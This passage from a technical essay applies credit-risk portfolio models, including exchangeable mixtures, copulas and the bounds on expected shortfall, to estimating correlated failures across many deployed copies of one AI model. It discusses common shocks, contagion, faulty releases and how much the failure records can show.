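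The beta mixture, with parameters a = 0.09 and b = 8.91, has a 99% VaR of 16.3% and an ES of 23.1%. The table compares the four laws and also shows ES at two higher confidence levels.

| Large fleet, p = 1%, ρ = 0.10 | 99% VaR | 99% ES | 99.5% ES | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rate law (32.3% or 0.68% fail) | 0.68% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Beta mixture | 16.3% | 23.1% | 27.7% | 38.0% |
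| Common-shock law | 0.90% | 10.9% | 20.9% | 100% |
| Frequent mild days (10.9% or none fail) | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Lowest possible | 0.68% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Highest possible | 32.3% | 32.3% | 45.4% | 100% |

Barrieu and Scandolo propose two measures of how much ES depends on the choice of a particular law. Their absolute measure is the highest possible ES divided by the chosen one, minus 1. For the beta mixture at 99% it is 0.40, so the true ES could be 40% higher than the estimate. Their relative measure is the difference between the highest possible ES and the chosen one, as a fraction of the whole range of possible values, and it is 0.43. At 99.9% the two measures are 1.63 and 0.70. An insurer that used the beta mixture at that level might need to multiply its estimate by 2.6, even if its values of p and ρ were correct.

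### Why the ranking depends on the confidence level

The common-shock law has the lowest possible ES at 99% and the highest possible at 99.9%, because the same shock fills a different share of the tail at each level. At 99%, it fills only about a tenth of the tail, and the ordinary days in the rest lower the average. The 99.9% tail is slightly narrower than the shock's probability, so it consists entirely of shock days. The law's ES rises above the beta mixture's somewhere between 99.5% and 99.9%.

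A comparison method in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (Ansari and Lütkebohmert, 2024) shows that such reversals are unavoidable. It applies to portfolios in which defaults are independent given a common risk factor and every borrower's default probability rises with that factor. With occasions ordered from calmest to worst, G(s) is the default probability added up over the calmest share s. If G is lower for one portfolio than for another at every s, defaults in the first are more concentrated in bad times. Ansari and Lütkebohmert prove that the first portfolio's loss is then higher in the convex order, so its ES is at least as high at every level.

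For a large fleet of copies, failures outside the calmest share α fall in the tail, so G(α) = p − (1−α) × ES. Comparing two G curves is therefore equivalent to comparing ES at every confidence level.

Two laws with the same p and ρ have the same variance, and laws with equal variance can be ranked in the convex order only if they are identical. So the ES ranking of any two different laws that match p and ρ reverses at some confidence level. For the two-rate law and the law of frequent mild days, it reverses below 99%. At 90%, their ES is 3.8% and 10.0%, respectively.

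The worst case for a given p and ρ is therefore undefined until someone picks α. Two buyers comparing the same two providers' fleets could prefer different ones if one buyer uses 99% ES and the other uses 99.9% ES, even when all the figures are correct.

### Less exposed than VaR, but still exposed

Much of the case for replacing VaR with ES in bank regulation rests on coherence, but another argument concerns unknown dependence. In *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014) compare how VaR and ES of the total loss respond when the distribution of each individual loss is known but the dependence between losses is completely unknown.

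Their first result is that ES changes gradually when the individual distributions stay fixed and the joint law changes gradually. But VaR can jump under the same conditions, as it does in the move from 1.00% to 1.01% in the two-rate law.

The second result is that, for large portfolios and under mild conditions, VaR has a wider range of possible values than ES, even if ES uses a somewhat lower confidence level. In one numerical example with twenty heavy-tailed losses, the 97.5% ES of the total lies between 266 and 690, while the 99% VaR lies between 48 and 1,144.

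For copies that either fail or do not, the advantage of ES over VaR can be very small. With p = 1% and ρ unknown, VaR in a large fleet can range from 0 to 100% and ES from 1% to 100%, so the ES range is only one percentage point narrower. For the 100 borrowers with p = 0.3%, VaR can range from 0 to 29 and ES from 1 to 30, which are equally wide ranges. The advantage is larger if ρ is fixed at 0.10 in the large fleet, where the ES range is 21 points wide and the VaR range is 32. Embrechts and colleagues caution that both measures have a "rather large" range in general and advise handling dependence with care whichever one is used.

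ES changes continuously with the probability of a common shock, but so steeply that its estimate can still be unstable. Each additional 0.1 percentage point of probability that the whole fleet fails adds almost ten points to the 99% ES, until that probability reaches 1%. Few records are long enough to measure the probability that precisely.

The same difficulty affects ρ, which the calculations above treated as known. Under the common-shock law, a year of 250 working days has about a 78% chance of containing no shock, and an analyst who had only that year's data would then estimate ρ as zero and the 99% ES as 0.9%. The interval from 10.9% to 32.3% is therefore only as reliable as the value of ρ used to calculate it.

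Assuming more about the joint failure law can narrow the range. Ansari and Lütkebohmert note that bounds based only on the individual default probabilities are typically too wide to be useful in practice. They instead limit how strongly each borrower may depend on the common factor, by setting either a range for a parameter or bounds on the copula, the function that joins the individual probabilities into a joint law. Their theorem gives the lowest and highest ES within those limits.

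The bounds narrow because of the limits on dependence, and those limits need justification. The rest of the framework, which assumes a common factor and independent failures given its value, allows every law in the last table. That includes the common-shock law, where the factor is harmless on 99.9% of occasions and makes every copy fail on the rest. Excluding that law requires evidence that no single cause can make all the copies fail together.

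## What credit-risk models show once they are calibrated alike

In practice, banks pick a standard model rather than search through every joint failure law that fits their p and ρ. By the late 1990s four models were prominent: CreditMetrics, KMV, CreditRisk+ and CreditPortfolioView. They are based on different explanations of why borrowers default, but with the same p and ρ they give similar loss estimates over much of the tail. If every reasonable law gave similar estimates, the wide ranges in the previous section would matter little in practice.

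### Four models, three mixing distributions

CreditMetrics and KMV start from the value of a company's assets. Borrower i has a latent variable Xᵢ, an unobserved score for the change in its asset value over the year:

Xᵢ = √r × Y + √(1−r) × εᵢ

Y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and εᵢ is borrower i's own luck. Y and the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Borrower i defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that this happens with probability p. The correlation between the latent variables Xᵢ and Xⱼ of any two borrowers is r. The latent variables are jointly normal, so their copula is Gaussian.

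Once Y is known, only the independent εᵢ remain random. Defaults are then independent, as in de Finetti's formula, and the shared default rate is

Q = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Y) / √(1−r) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This Q has a probit-normal distribution. With p = 5% and r = 20%, it is 3.3% in a median year and 25% in a one-in-a-hundred bad year.

In CreditRisk+, the default rate depends directly on gamma-distributed economic factors rather than on asset values. Frey and McNeil show that with a single factor and identical borrowers, Q has very nearly a beta distribution. CreditPortfolioView puts a normally distributed index Z of macroeconomic variables through a logistic curve, Q = 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), which gives Q a logit-normal distribution.

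*A Comparative Anatomy of Credit Risk Models* (Gordy, 1998) showed that CreditMetrics and CreditRisk+ have similar mathematical structures despite their different presentation. Koyluoglu and Hickman published a common framework for the industry models in the same year. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) proved that a latent variable model can be rewritten as a mixture if its latent variables are independent given a few common factors.

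Each of the three distributions has two parameters, so p and ρ determine it completely. The latent correlation r differs from the failure correlation ρ. In the example above, r is 20% but ρ is 5.78%.

### Similar estimates at the 99% level

Frey and McNeil gave the three distributions the same p and ρ and calculated VaR and ES for a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers, using the large-portfolio approximation. The table shows the number of defaults.

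| 1,000 borrowers, p = 5% | CreditRisk+ | CreditMetrics/KMV | CreditPortfolioView |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2.55%: 99% VaR | 162 | 169 | 175 |
| ρ = 2.55%: 99% ES | 186 | 200 | 214 |
| ρ = 2.55%: 99.9% ES | 241 | 271 | 301 |
| ρ = 5.78%: 99% VaR | 237 | 250 | 268 |
| ρ = 5.78%: 99% ES | 282 | 308 | 344 |
| ρ = 5.78%: 99.9% ES | 380 | 439 | 514 |

At the higher correlation, the largest 99% ES is 22% above the smallest. The bounds in the previous section allow values from 105 to 571 for the same p and ρ, so the three models span about an eighth of that range. The gap between the largest and smallest ES widens further into the tail, reaching 35% at the 99.9% level.

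The figures are closer still for safer borrowers. Frey and McNeil (2001), in *Modelling Dependent Defaults*, simulated 10,000 borrowers with p = 0.5% and ρ = 0.18%. The 99% VaR was 148 defaults with the beta distribution, 155 with the probit-normal and 158 with the logit-normal. The 95% VaR was 108 or 109 defaults with all three distributions.

The models also give similar results when ρ is larger. In the large fleet with p = 1% and ρ = 0.10, the 99% ES is 23.1% under the beta mixture and 24.5% under a probit-normal mixture.

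Frey and McNeil (2003) added a fourth mixing distribution and found that the tails diverged only beyond the 99% quantile. They concluded that the form of the mixing distribution is "of minor importance" once p and ρ are fixed. By their account, an analyst should focus on estimating ρ.

### The same p and ρ with very different tails

Babbs and Johnson (1999) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*. They compared the industry models with the lowest and highest probabilities that any exchangeable law could give. Their example has 1,000 credits with p = 5% and ρ = 7.66%, giving 50 expected defaults with a standard deviation of 60.7.

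| Number of defaults | CreditRisk+ | CreditMetrics/KMV | CreditPortfolioView | Possible range, any exchangeable law | Highest, mixtures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 15.2% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 0.1% to 48.8% | 40.3% |
| 200 or more | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0 to 14.1% | 10.5% |
| 500 or more | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0 to 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 750 or more | 0.0012% | 0.0004% | 0.0029% | 0 to 0.7% | 0.7% |
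| All 1,000 | 0.00000% | 0.00000% | 0.00000% | 0 to 0.4% | 0.4% |

The three models give a 3.3% or 3.4% probability of 200 or more defaults, but their shared calibration allows any probability from 0 to 14.1%. The distribution that reaches the maximum has exactly 200 defaults with probability 14.1%, and 25 or 26 otherwise. Requiring the distribution to be a mixture lowers the maximum only to 10.5%.

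The models match almost perfectly at 200 defaults partly because their tail curves cross near that point. Two different distributions with the same mean and variance must have tail curves that cross at least twice. CreditRisk+ gives the highest probability of 100 or more defaults and CreditPortfolioView the lowest, but at 500 the order is reversed. Comparing the models near 200 therefore makes them look more alike than they are.

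The three models' probabilities of 750 or more defaults differ sevenfold. Two versions of one model can differ even more. The CreditRisk+ column uses a gamma distribution for the default rate. A beta distribution, which is almost the same at ordinary default rates, gives a probability of about 4 in 100 million, some 300 times lower. Such differences barely affect the 99% ES, because the event is so rare under either version. But if the event had its highest possible probability, 0.7%, it would by itself contribute more than half of the fleet to the 99% ES.

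The last row matters most for copies of an AI model. In all three industry models, the probability that every borrower defaults is practically zero, but with the same p and ρ it can be as high as 0.4%. Frey and McNeil derived the same limit in 2001 for large portfolios. The law that attains it is the common-shock law, which they describe as an illustration of the remaining model risk, not as a realistic model of lending.

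A smooth distribution of default rates seems a fair description of borrowers. A recession raises default rates across the economy, but companies have different customers, debts and managers, and no one expects them all to default in the same year. The beta, probit-normal and logit-normal distributions all assume this, since none of them puts positive probability on a default rate of exactly 100%. Their similar results show that smooth curves with the same mean and variance tend to be similar up to about the 99th percentile. The results are not evidence that a common shock is absent, because all three distributions assume it is.

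The disagreement is also about how far into the tail to look. Babbs and Johnson note that banks often set their capital at the 99.90th or 99.95th percentile, where the models' results already differ. They quote a warning from the published version of Gordy's paper that capital decisions depend on higher moments of the loss distribution, which the available data cannot estimate with any precision. Those moments are the probabilities that three, four or more given borrowers all default.

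### The t copula and tail dependence

CreditMetrics and KMV assume that latent variables are jointly normal, but a default-threshold model doesn't require this. Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler tried a multivariate t distribution instead in a short 2001 article, and Frey and McNeil give the details in their paper of the same year. They multiply every borrower's normal latent variable by the same random factor, √(ν/W), where W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When W is small, all the latent variables spread out at once, and more of them fall below their thresholds. Frey and McNeil suggest that this second common factor could represent a shock to liquidity or risk appetite across the banking system.

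The number of degrees of freedom, ν, controls how variable the factor is. As ν grows, the model approaches the Gaussian one. For 10,000 borrowers with p = 0.5% and a latent correlation of 3.8%, the expected number of defaults was 50 in every case, but the 99% VaR was 157 defaults in the Gaussian case, 261 with ν = 50, 589 with ν = 10 and 1,074 with ν = 4. For safer borrowers, with p = 0.06%, going from the Gaussian case to ν = 4 raised the 99% VaR from 21 to 126 but lowered the 95% VaR from 14 to 3.

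These comparisons hold the latent correlation r fixed, so ρ rises as ν falls. When Frey and McNeil repeated the exercise with matched ρ, almost none of the effect remained. The 99% VaR was 155 with the Gaussian copula and 154 with the t copula.

However, the matched test covers only mild versions of the t copula. It used 100 degrees of freedom (ν), which makes the copula nearly Gaussian. ν had to be this high because all the borrowers share W, which links them even when r is zero. With few degrees of freedom, the failure correlation would have exceeded the target of 0.18% whatever the value of r. For riskier borrowers, with p = 7.5% and ρ = 2.92%, ν could be as low as 20, and the gap was again small (2,214 against 2,181).

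The property that separates the two copulas is tail dependence. Take two latent variables and a small probability u, and ask how likely the second is to be among its lowest share u of values if the first is among its own. The coefficient of lower tail dependence is the limit of this probability as u shrinks to zero:

λ = lim C(u, u)/u

where C(u, u) is the probability that both are that low. For the Gaussian copula λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1, so sufficiently extreme falls become practically independent. For a t copula with ν = 4, λ is about 7.6% even if the latent variables are uncorrelated.

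When u = p, C(u, u)/u is the probability that a second copy fails given that the first does, which equals p + ρ(1−p). An analyst who has measured p and ρ for a particular kind of failure can therefore calculate this probability directly, and λ adds no information about pairs. λ matters when the analyst measures ρ on common, minor failures and then uses the same copula for rare, serious ones, because ρ tends to λ as p shrinks.

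For example, a Gaussian copula and a Clayton copula, which has lower-tail dependence, can both match the values used to compare the three models, p = 5% and ρ = 5.78%. If the threshold moves so that p is 0.1%, ρ drops to 0.6% under the Gaussian copula but only to 1.9% under the Clayton copula. A record of minor failures that fits both copulas equally well therefore leaves the correlation of serious failures uncertain by a factor of about three.

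### Failure rates that rise with one factor

To narrow the range of possible ES values, Ansari and Lütkebohmert limit how strongly each borrower may depend on a common factor. They also assume that every borrower's default probability rises as that factor gets worse.

In a large portfolio of identical borrowers, the worst 1% of occasions are those on which the common factor is in its worst 1%. The 99% ES, as a share of the portfolio, is therefore the probability that a borrower defaults on such an occasion. Bounding ES then means bounding how strongly one borrower depends on the factor.

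Ansari and Lütkebohmert illustrate this with 1,000 loans, p = 2%, and three copulas for the link between a borrower's latent variable and the factor. The Clayton copula makes the two strongly dependent when both are very low, which is where defaults occur. Its mirror image, the survival Clayton copula, makes them strongly dependent when both are high and nearly independent in the default region. The Gaussian copula lies between these two. For each copula, the two authors vary the strength of dependence over an interval. For the Gaussian copula, this interval corresponds to latent correlations from 12% to 24%, the limits in the Basel capital formula.

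They fix the loss on each default at 10% of the loan, so multiplying their ES figures by ten gives the share of borrowers that default. The middle column gives the failure correlation that each copula implies at its central setting.

| Copula | ρ at central setting | 99% ES, share of borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival Clayton | 0.4% | 4.2% to 4.9% |
| Gaussian | 2.8% | 11.7% to 20.0% |
| Clayton | 21% | 44.5% to 65.6% |

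The three intervals do not overlap, and Ansari and Lütkebohmert conclude that capturing tail dependence matters more than parameter uncertainty within each model. But they matched the copulas on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between a borrower's latent variable and the factor, so ρ is almost eight times as high for the Clayton copula as for the Gaussian.

Much of the gap comes from that mismatch. At the central settings, ES is 14.7% with the Gaussian copula and about 53.5% with the Clayton. In a portfolio of this size, no distribution with p = 2% and ρ = 2.8% could have an ES above roughly 25.5%. So at least 28 of the 39 percentage points between the two figures require a higher ρ, and an analyst with a good estimate of ρ would have ruled out at least one of the copulas.

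The choice of copula also matters less in a portfolio with a few dominant borrowers. Ansari and Lütkebohmert repeat the exercise for the Inter-American Development Bank, whose 26 borrowing countries include three that each account for about 14% of its loans. The 99% ES is between 3.3% and 3.5% of the portfolio with the Gaussian copula and between 4.3% and 4.9% with the Clayton. When they also let the loss on each default vary at random, the ES is between 11.1% and 11.4% with every copula. The choice of copula may also matter less for an insurer whose AI exposure consists mostly of two or three very large clients.

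Assuming that the failure rate rises with a common factor does not, on its own, narrow the range for identical copies. If all the copies have the same failure rate Q on a given occasion, one can rank the occasions by Q and use the rank as the common factor. The failure rate then rises with the factor, whatever the distribution of Q.

The assumption is restrictive only when the units respond differently to the same cause. For example, a rise in the oil price may ruin an airline and rescue an oil producer. Copies of one AI model could also respond differently if they do different jobs. If an update made the model more reluctant to approve payments, firms that count a missed fraud as a failure would see fewer failures, while those that count a blocked legitimate payment as a failure would see more.

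For such cases, Ansari and Lütkebohmert prove a result that does not need the assumption. Rearranging each unit's failure rates so that every unit has its worst rate on the same occasion, its second worst on the next, and so on, never lowers the ES of the total loss. An analyst who wrongly assumes that all the copies have their worst failure rates together will therefore overstate ES, as long as the individual failure rates are right.

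The substantial narrowing in the table comes from choosing a copula family and an interval for its parameter. Credit analysts have some independent evidence for these choices. For example, Ansari and Lütkebohmert regress the stock market indices of four Latin American countries on a regional index and obtain latent correlations between 11% and 27%. Stock prices move every day, including in the many years without a default. A record of only whether each copy failed contains no comparable evidence, so using an interval from Basel for a fleet of copies would be unjustified.

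### Occasions count, copies do not

A fleet of a million copies produces a million failure indicators on every occasion, so a record can look far more informative than it is. Frey and McNeil (2001) show that an estimate of p converges only with repeated observations of the whole group, because a larger portfolio does not remove the variation in Q. Averaging the failing share over n independent occasions divides its variance by n.

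With p = 1%, ρ = 0.10 and n = 50 occasions, the standard error of the estimated p is 0.46 percentage points for 100 copies and 0.44 for a million. The 50 million indicators from the larger fleet give about as precise an estimate of p as 500 independent ones would, since n/ρ = 50/0.10 = 500.

There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 occasions is among the worst 1% that determine the 99% ES, however many copies the fleet has.

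ρ is harder to estimate accurately than p. In their 2003 paper, Frey and McNeil simulated 20 years of default data 5,000 times and compared three estimation methods. For borrowers with p = 1.12% and ρ = 0.64%, roughly a BB rating, the typical error in p was 20% of its true value. The typical error in ρ was 48% with the best method, which fits a beta distribution by maximum likelihood, and up to 63% with the others.

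The best method worked almost as well when the data came from a probit-normal or Clayton-based mixture as when they really came from a beta. Frey and McNeil attribute this to the similarity of smooth, single-peaked distributions with the same first two moments. None of their experiments used data with a common shock, where this similarity would not hold.

They also simulated 100 records, each covering 20 years of defaults among 400 borrowers whose latent variables had a t distribution with ν = 10, and estimated ν from each record. The true 99% VaR was about 80 defaults, against 58 for a Gaussian model, and most of the estimates of ν gave a VaR close to 80. So even 20 occasions can be enough to choose between two laws. But the analyst in this experiment had to estimate only ν, and already knew that the law was a t copula, what the individual default probabilities were, and how each borrower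 depended on the common factors. The analyst could estimate ν from the record because its value also affects defaults in ordinary years, whereas a common shock has no effect on the record until it occurs.

Suppose a fleet has operated for 1,000 independent occasions without a total failure. If each occasion has probability s of a total failure, the chance of this record is (1−s)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when s is 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence limit on s. A common shock with that probability would account for 30% of the worst 1% of occasions and raise the 99% ES by up to 30 percentage points. At the 99.9% level, it would account for the whole tail, and ES would be 100% of the fleet.

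The true probability of a total failure may be far lower, or zero. But to bring the possible addition to the 99% ES below one percentage point by observation alone, we would need about 30,000 occasions without a total failure. With one occasion per working day and 250 working days a year, that would take 120 years, and a larger fleet would not shorten it.

Even 1,000 days may not be 1,000 independent trials. Frey and McNeil caution that economic cycles link one year's defaults to the next. Similarly, the same AI model may run unchanged for months. If a total failure could come only from a faulty release, and the 1,000 days covered 20 releases, there would be only 20 relevant trials. The upper limit would then be about 14% per release.

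## When identical copies count as exchangeable

Exchangeability is a condition on how copies of an AI model fail, and their weights are only one cause of failure. Copies that share every weight may therefore not be exchangeable, even though they seem a much stronger case than companies with the same credit rating, which credit analysts often treat as interchangeable.

One copy of an AI model may approve payments at a bank, with access to accounts and a memory of past customers, while another drafts replies to hotel guests. The copies have different prompts, tools, users and hardware, and a mistake costs the bank far more than the hotel.

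*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* uses a score function that equals 1 on every input that makes a program fail and 0 on the rest, and a usage distribution that gives the probability of each input. Averaging the score over the usage distribution gives the failure probability, p. Identical code can therefore have a different failure probability in each environment, because usage can differ. If an AI model misreads one scanned invoice in 20 and one typed invoice in 1,000, a firm whose invoices are half scanned and half typed has p = 2.55%, and a firm that receives only typed ones has p = 0.1%.

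### Shuffling the labels

If every failure costs the same, such differences do not affect the bounds on the total loss. Take any joint failure law for N copies, however lopsided, and write each copy's name on a card. On every occasion, shuffle the cards and deal them to positions 1 to N. Let Yᵢ be the failure indicator of whichever copy lands in position i. The sum of the Yᵢ has the same terms as the sum of the Xᵢ in a different order, so the number of failures S is unchanged. Every set of k positions is also equally likely to hold the k failed copies, so

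P(exactly these k positions fail) = P(S = k) / C(N,k)

The right-hand side depends only on k, which means that the shuffled law is exchangeable.

In the earlier fleet of three, copies A and B shared a server and failed together without C on 3% of occasions. Shuffling spreads that 3% evenly over the three pairs, 1% each, and replaces the solo failure rates of 1%, 1% and 4% with their average, 2%. The result is the exchangeable fleet we compared with the original.

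*The Bernoulli structure of discrete distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2024) describes all the joint laws that share a given distribution of S. Exactly one is exchangeable. The others are weighted averages of extreme laws, in which, for each k, the same k copies fail whenever there are k failures. If every number of failures is possible, there are nine extreme laws for three copies and about 32 quadrillion for ten. The exchangeable law has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, because randomly shuffling the copies preserves the number of failures but discards all information about which copies failed.

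The bounds we found by searching exchangeable laws therefore hold for any dependence between the copies. An insurer doesn't have to assume that the copies are alike, but without that assumption p and ρ have different meanings. In the formula for ρ, p becomes the average failure probability, and the probability that two copies both fail becomes p₂, its average over all pairs. The resulting ρ isn't the average of the pairwise correlations. For example, if one copy of ten always fails and the other nine never do, their failures are independent, but the formula gives −1/9. It gives the same value when ten copies compete for nine places, because S is always 1 in both cases.

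An auditor can estimate both averages without knowing which copies failed. Fontana and colleagues derive the formula p₂ = E[S(S−1)] / (N(N−1)) for exchangeable laws, and randomly shuffling the copies' labels extends it to all other laws. With S/N in place of Q, the two closed formulas for a large fleet also hold for a finite fleet under any dependence, because they use only the mean and variance of a share between 0 and 1.

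### One copy with half the exposure

The argument does not hold when losses differ, because the total then depends on which copies fail. Suppose the failure of one copy out of ten would cost its firm 9, and the failure of each of the others would cost 1. The large copy then accounts for half of the total exposure of 18. Suppose also that every copy has p = 1%, and that nine copies fail on 1% of occasions, one copy fails on another 1%, and none fail on the rest.

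The large copy might run in one data centre and the nine small ones in another, with each centre down on 1% of days but never both on the same day. The loss is then 9 whichever centre goes down. If the copies are exchangeable instead, the large copy is one of those that fail on 90% of the days when nine copies fail, and the loss on those days is 17.

| Ten copies, p = 1% for each, same distribution of S | 99% ES | Share of exposure |
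|---|---|---|
| Large copy never fails with the small ones | 9 | 50% |
| Exchangeable | 16.2 | 90% |
| Large copy always among the nine that fail | 17 | 94% |

Every law with these individual failure probabilities and this distribution of S gives an ES between 9 and 17, inclusive. If only p is fixed, ES can be as high as 18. In their work on unequal losses, Fontana and Semeraro prove that the all-or-nothing law is the highest in the convex order, so it has the highest ES at every confidence level.

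The variance formulas apply here only if they use the share of exposure lost instead of the failing share. Each pair of copies then counts in proportion to the product of the two copies' exposures. The nine pairs that include the large copy together have more than twice the weight of the other 36, so an auditor with time to study only a few pairs should start with those nine.

An insurer that covers only part of a fleet has a similar problem, since the copies it doesn't cover have an exposure of zero. Fontana and Semeraro's 2024 paper shows that if only the distribution of S is known, the probability that k particular copies all fail can be anywhere from P(S = N) to P(S ≥ k). For two copies in this example, the range is 0 to 1%.

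### From tested copies to untested ones

Reordering the copies is only a step in a proof and does not move the real ones. Tests on one copy can predict how another will behave only if the two are actually alike.

Suppose 90 of 100 copies answer questions and fail 0.1% of the time, while the other ten make payments and fail 5% of the time. A provider that tests only the question-answering copies will underestimate the failure probability of the payment copies by a factor of 50.

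Picking the test copies at random would help because it shuffles the labels. The average result would then be an unbiased estimate of the fleet's average p, which is 0.59%. But a random sample of 20 would contain no payment copy about one time in ten. It also would not show how a copy that someone deploys next month with a new tool will behave.

### Why copies might share a failure rate

Most credit-risk models assume not only that failures are exchangeable but also that they are independent given a shared failure rate Q. De Finetti's theorem guarantees this conditional independence for an infinite exchangeable sequence, but a fleet made exchangeable by shuffling its copies is finite and need not be part of such a sequence.

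Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the same structure from a physical process in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Their NASA report deals with critical systems such as flight control, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. They treat each version as a random draw from a population of programs, and θ(x) is the proportion of that population that fails on input x. Given the input, the drawn versions fail independently, each with probability θ(x), so θ(X) plays the role of Q. Over all inputs, the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time,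 compared with 25% for independent coins.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and between 1% and 10% of versions fail on the rest. The failure correlation is only about 0.03. A vote among five versions cut the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if failures had been independent. Reaching one failure in a billion took seventeen versions instead of five. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how such failures coincide, so they worked with the whole distribution of θ(X).

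Eckhardt and Lee's model is symmetric because every version is drawn at random from the same population. A fleet of AI copies is a single draw used many times. If the copies are deterministic and all receive the same input, they either all fail or all succeed. Eckhardt and Lee mention this extreme, in which all versions share the same faults and redundancy has no benefit.

Firms usually send their copies different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that choosing inputs and choosing programs can swap roles in its probability model, so we can keep the program fixed and let the inputs vary. If each copy's input is drawn independently from the same day's mix, each copy fails with a probability equal to the share of that mix on which the AI model fails. Given the mix, failures are independent. Identical weights help because they make the same inputs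 hard for every copy.

Suppose that every day 1% of inputs cause a failure, and that 100 firms, each running one copy, draw their inputs independently. The 99% ES is 4.4 failed copies. If 30 of the firms instead receive the same document from a common supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 30 copies fail on it, and ES rises to 30.7. Each firm's failure probability is still 1%, and the share of inputs that cause failures is still the same every day.

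Including the document in the description of the occasion could restore independence. But any failures become trivially independent if the description is detailed enough, so the assumption is useful only if one number, the same for every copy, describes the occasion well enough.

### Groups with different failure rates

If copies fall into groups with different uses, the weaker assumption of partial exchangeability may be more realistic. Under this assumption, relabelling copies within a group does not change the joint distribution of failures, but swapping copies between groups may. *Chaoticity for multi-class systems and exchangeability within classes* (2007) gives the corresponding version of de Finetti's theorem for infinite groups. Each group has its own random failure rate, and given all the rates, failures are independent within and between groups.

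The groups' failure rates may still depend on one another. Suppose 5,000 copies check invoices and 5,000 answer customers. In each group, 20% of copies fail on 1% of days and none fail on the others. The 99% ES is 20% of the fleet if the bad days coincide, 10% if they never coincide, and 10.1% if they are independent. Within each group, p and ρ are the same in all three cases, so an analyst could not distinguish the cases from separate records for each group and would need to compare the groups day by day.

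With equal losses, ignoring the groups does little harm as long as Q is the average failure rate across the fleet on that day. If the individual rates that day are qᵢ, with average q, and failures are independent given these rates, the variance of S is

N q(1 − q) − Σ(qᵢ − q)²

which is never more than it would be if every copy had the rate q. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that S is also lower in the convex order, so using the average rate can overstate ES but not understate it.

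Real groups are finite, so the description by rates can fail, as it does for a single finite fleet. Even then, Graham (2009) shows in *Convergence of multi-class systems of fixed possibly infinite sizes* that once we know the number of failures in each group, the failed copies are a draw without replacement within each group, independent of the draws in the other groups.

*Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) shows that we can write any exchangeable law for a finite number of copies as a mixture of independent ones if we allow negative weights. For example, if exactly one of two copies fails on each occasion, a weight of 2 on a failure rate of one half and weights of −½ each on the rates 0 and 1 give the right probabilities. Because probabilities cannot be negative, these weights do not describe a shared condition that varies from day to day.

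Smaller groups make the assumption safer but less informative. If every copy has a group to itself, partial exchangeability rules out nothing.

### Failures that spread and copies that compete

A shared rate also does not describe copies that cause one another to fail. For example, suppose each copy has an independent 0.001% daily chance of writing a false entry into a memory that all the others read, and a single false entry brings down the whole fleet. With 100 copies, the fleet fails on 0.1% of days and the 99% ES is 10% of the fleet. With 1,000 copies, it fails on 0.995% of days and the ES is 99.5%.

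At either fleet size, the copies are exchangeable and their all-or-nothing failure law is a mixture. The error comes from using the mixing distribution Q from one size at the other. In de Finetti's formula, adding copies doesn't change how the existing ones fail, so a risk manager who measured Q in the smaller fleet would expect ES to stay near 10%. With contagion, each new copy makes the others more likely to fail, so Q changes with fleet size.

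Copies that work in a chain, each passing its output to the next, are also not exchangeable. Suppose each of 100 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of making an error, and an error makes every later copy fail too. The first copy then fails 0.1% of the time and the last 9.5%, although their weights are identical. The bounds for the total are still valid if we shuffle the labels and set p to the average failure rate, 4.9%.

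Copies that respond to one another can also produce patterns that no mixture can produce. Suppose 100 copies each choose one of two servers at random, and a server drops all its requests if it receives more than 60. About 3.5% of the time, one server is overloaded and at least 61 copies fail together; otherwise none do. A mixture can't produce this pattern because any failure rate strictly between 0 and 1 gives some probability to every count, including the counts from 1 to 60.

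The 99% ES is about 64 copies, even though nothing outside the fleet varies. With 10,000 copies and servers that can each handle 6,000 requests, an overload would practically never happen. A larger fleet therefore reduces the risk here, although it increased the risk with the shared memory. If identical copies all reasoned their way to the same server, they would all fail every time.

### When the AI model changes

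Copies of a model can be exchangeable with each other even if days are not. Eckhardt and Lee assume a stationary series of independent inputs, so the mix of inputs stays the same over time. They also assume that the programs stay fixed, but AI providers replace their models.

Suppose one release in ten has a constant failure rate of 2%, and the others have a constant rate of 0.05%. A long daily record of any one release would then show independent failures and a ρ of zero. Across releases, ρ is 0.014, and the 99% ES of a large fleet is 2% for a day under a future release of unknown quality. An analyst who had seen only a good release would estimate the ES at 0.05%, which is forty times too low.

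During an update, some copies may run the old release while others run the new one, so the groups of exchangeable copies change from day to day. Operators can use staggered updates to limit the damage from a faulty release. If faulty releases would bring down the whole fleet on 0.1% of days, they add about 10 percentage points to the 99% ES. Installing each release on 5% of copies first reduces this to half a percentage point, provided that the fault appears in those copies and the operator withdraws the release before installing it on the rest.

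### Explicit shocks in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers model shared failures as separate events. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines a common-cause group as a set of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause or causes. These components are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For AI copies, the counterparts might be the task, the weights, the release schedule and the cloud host, so copies with identical weights could still differ in the other three.

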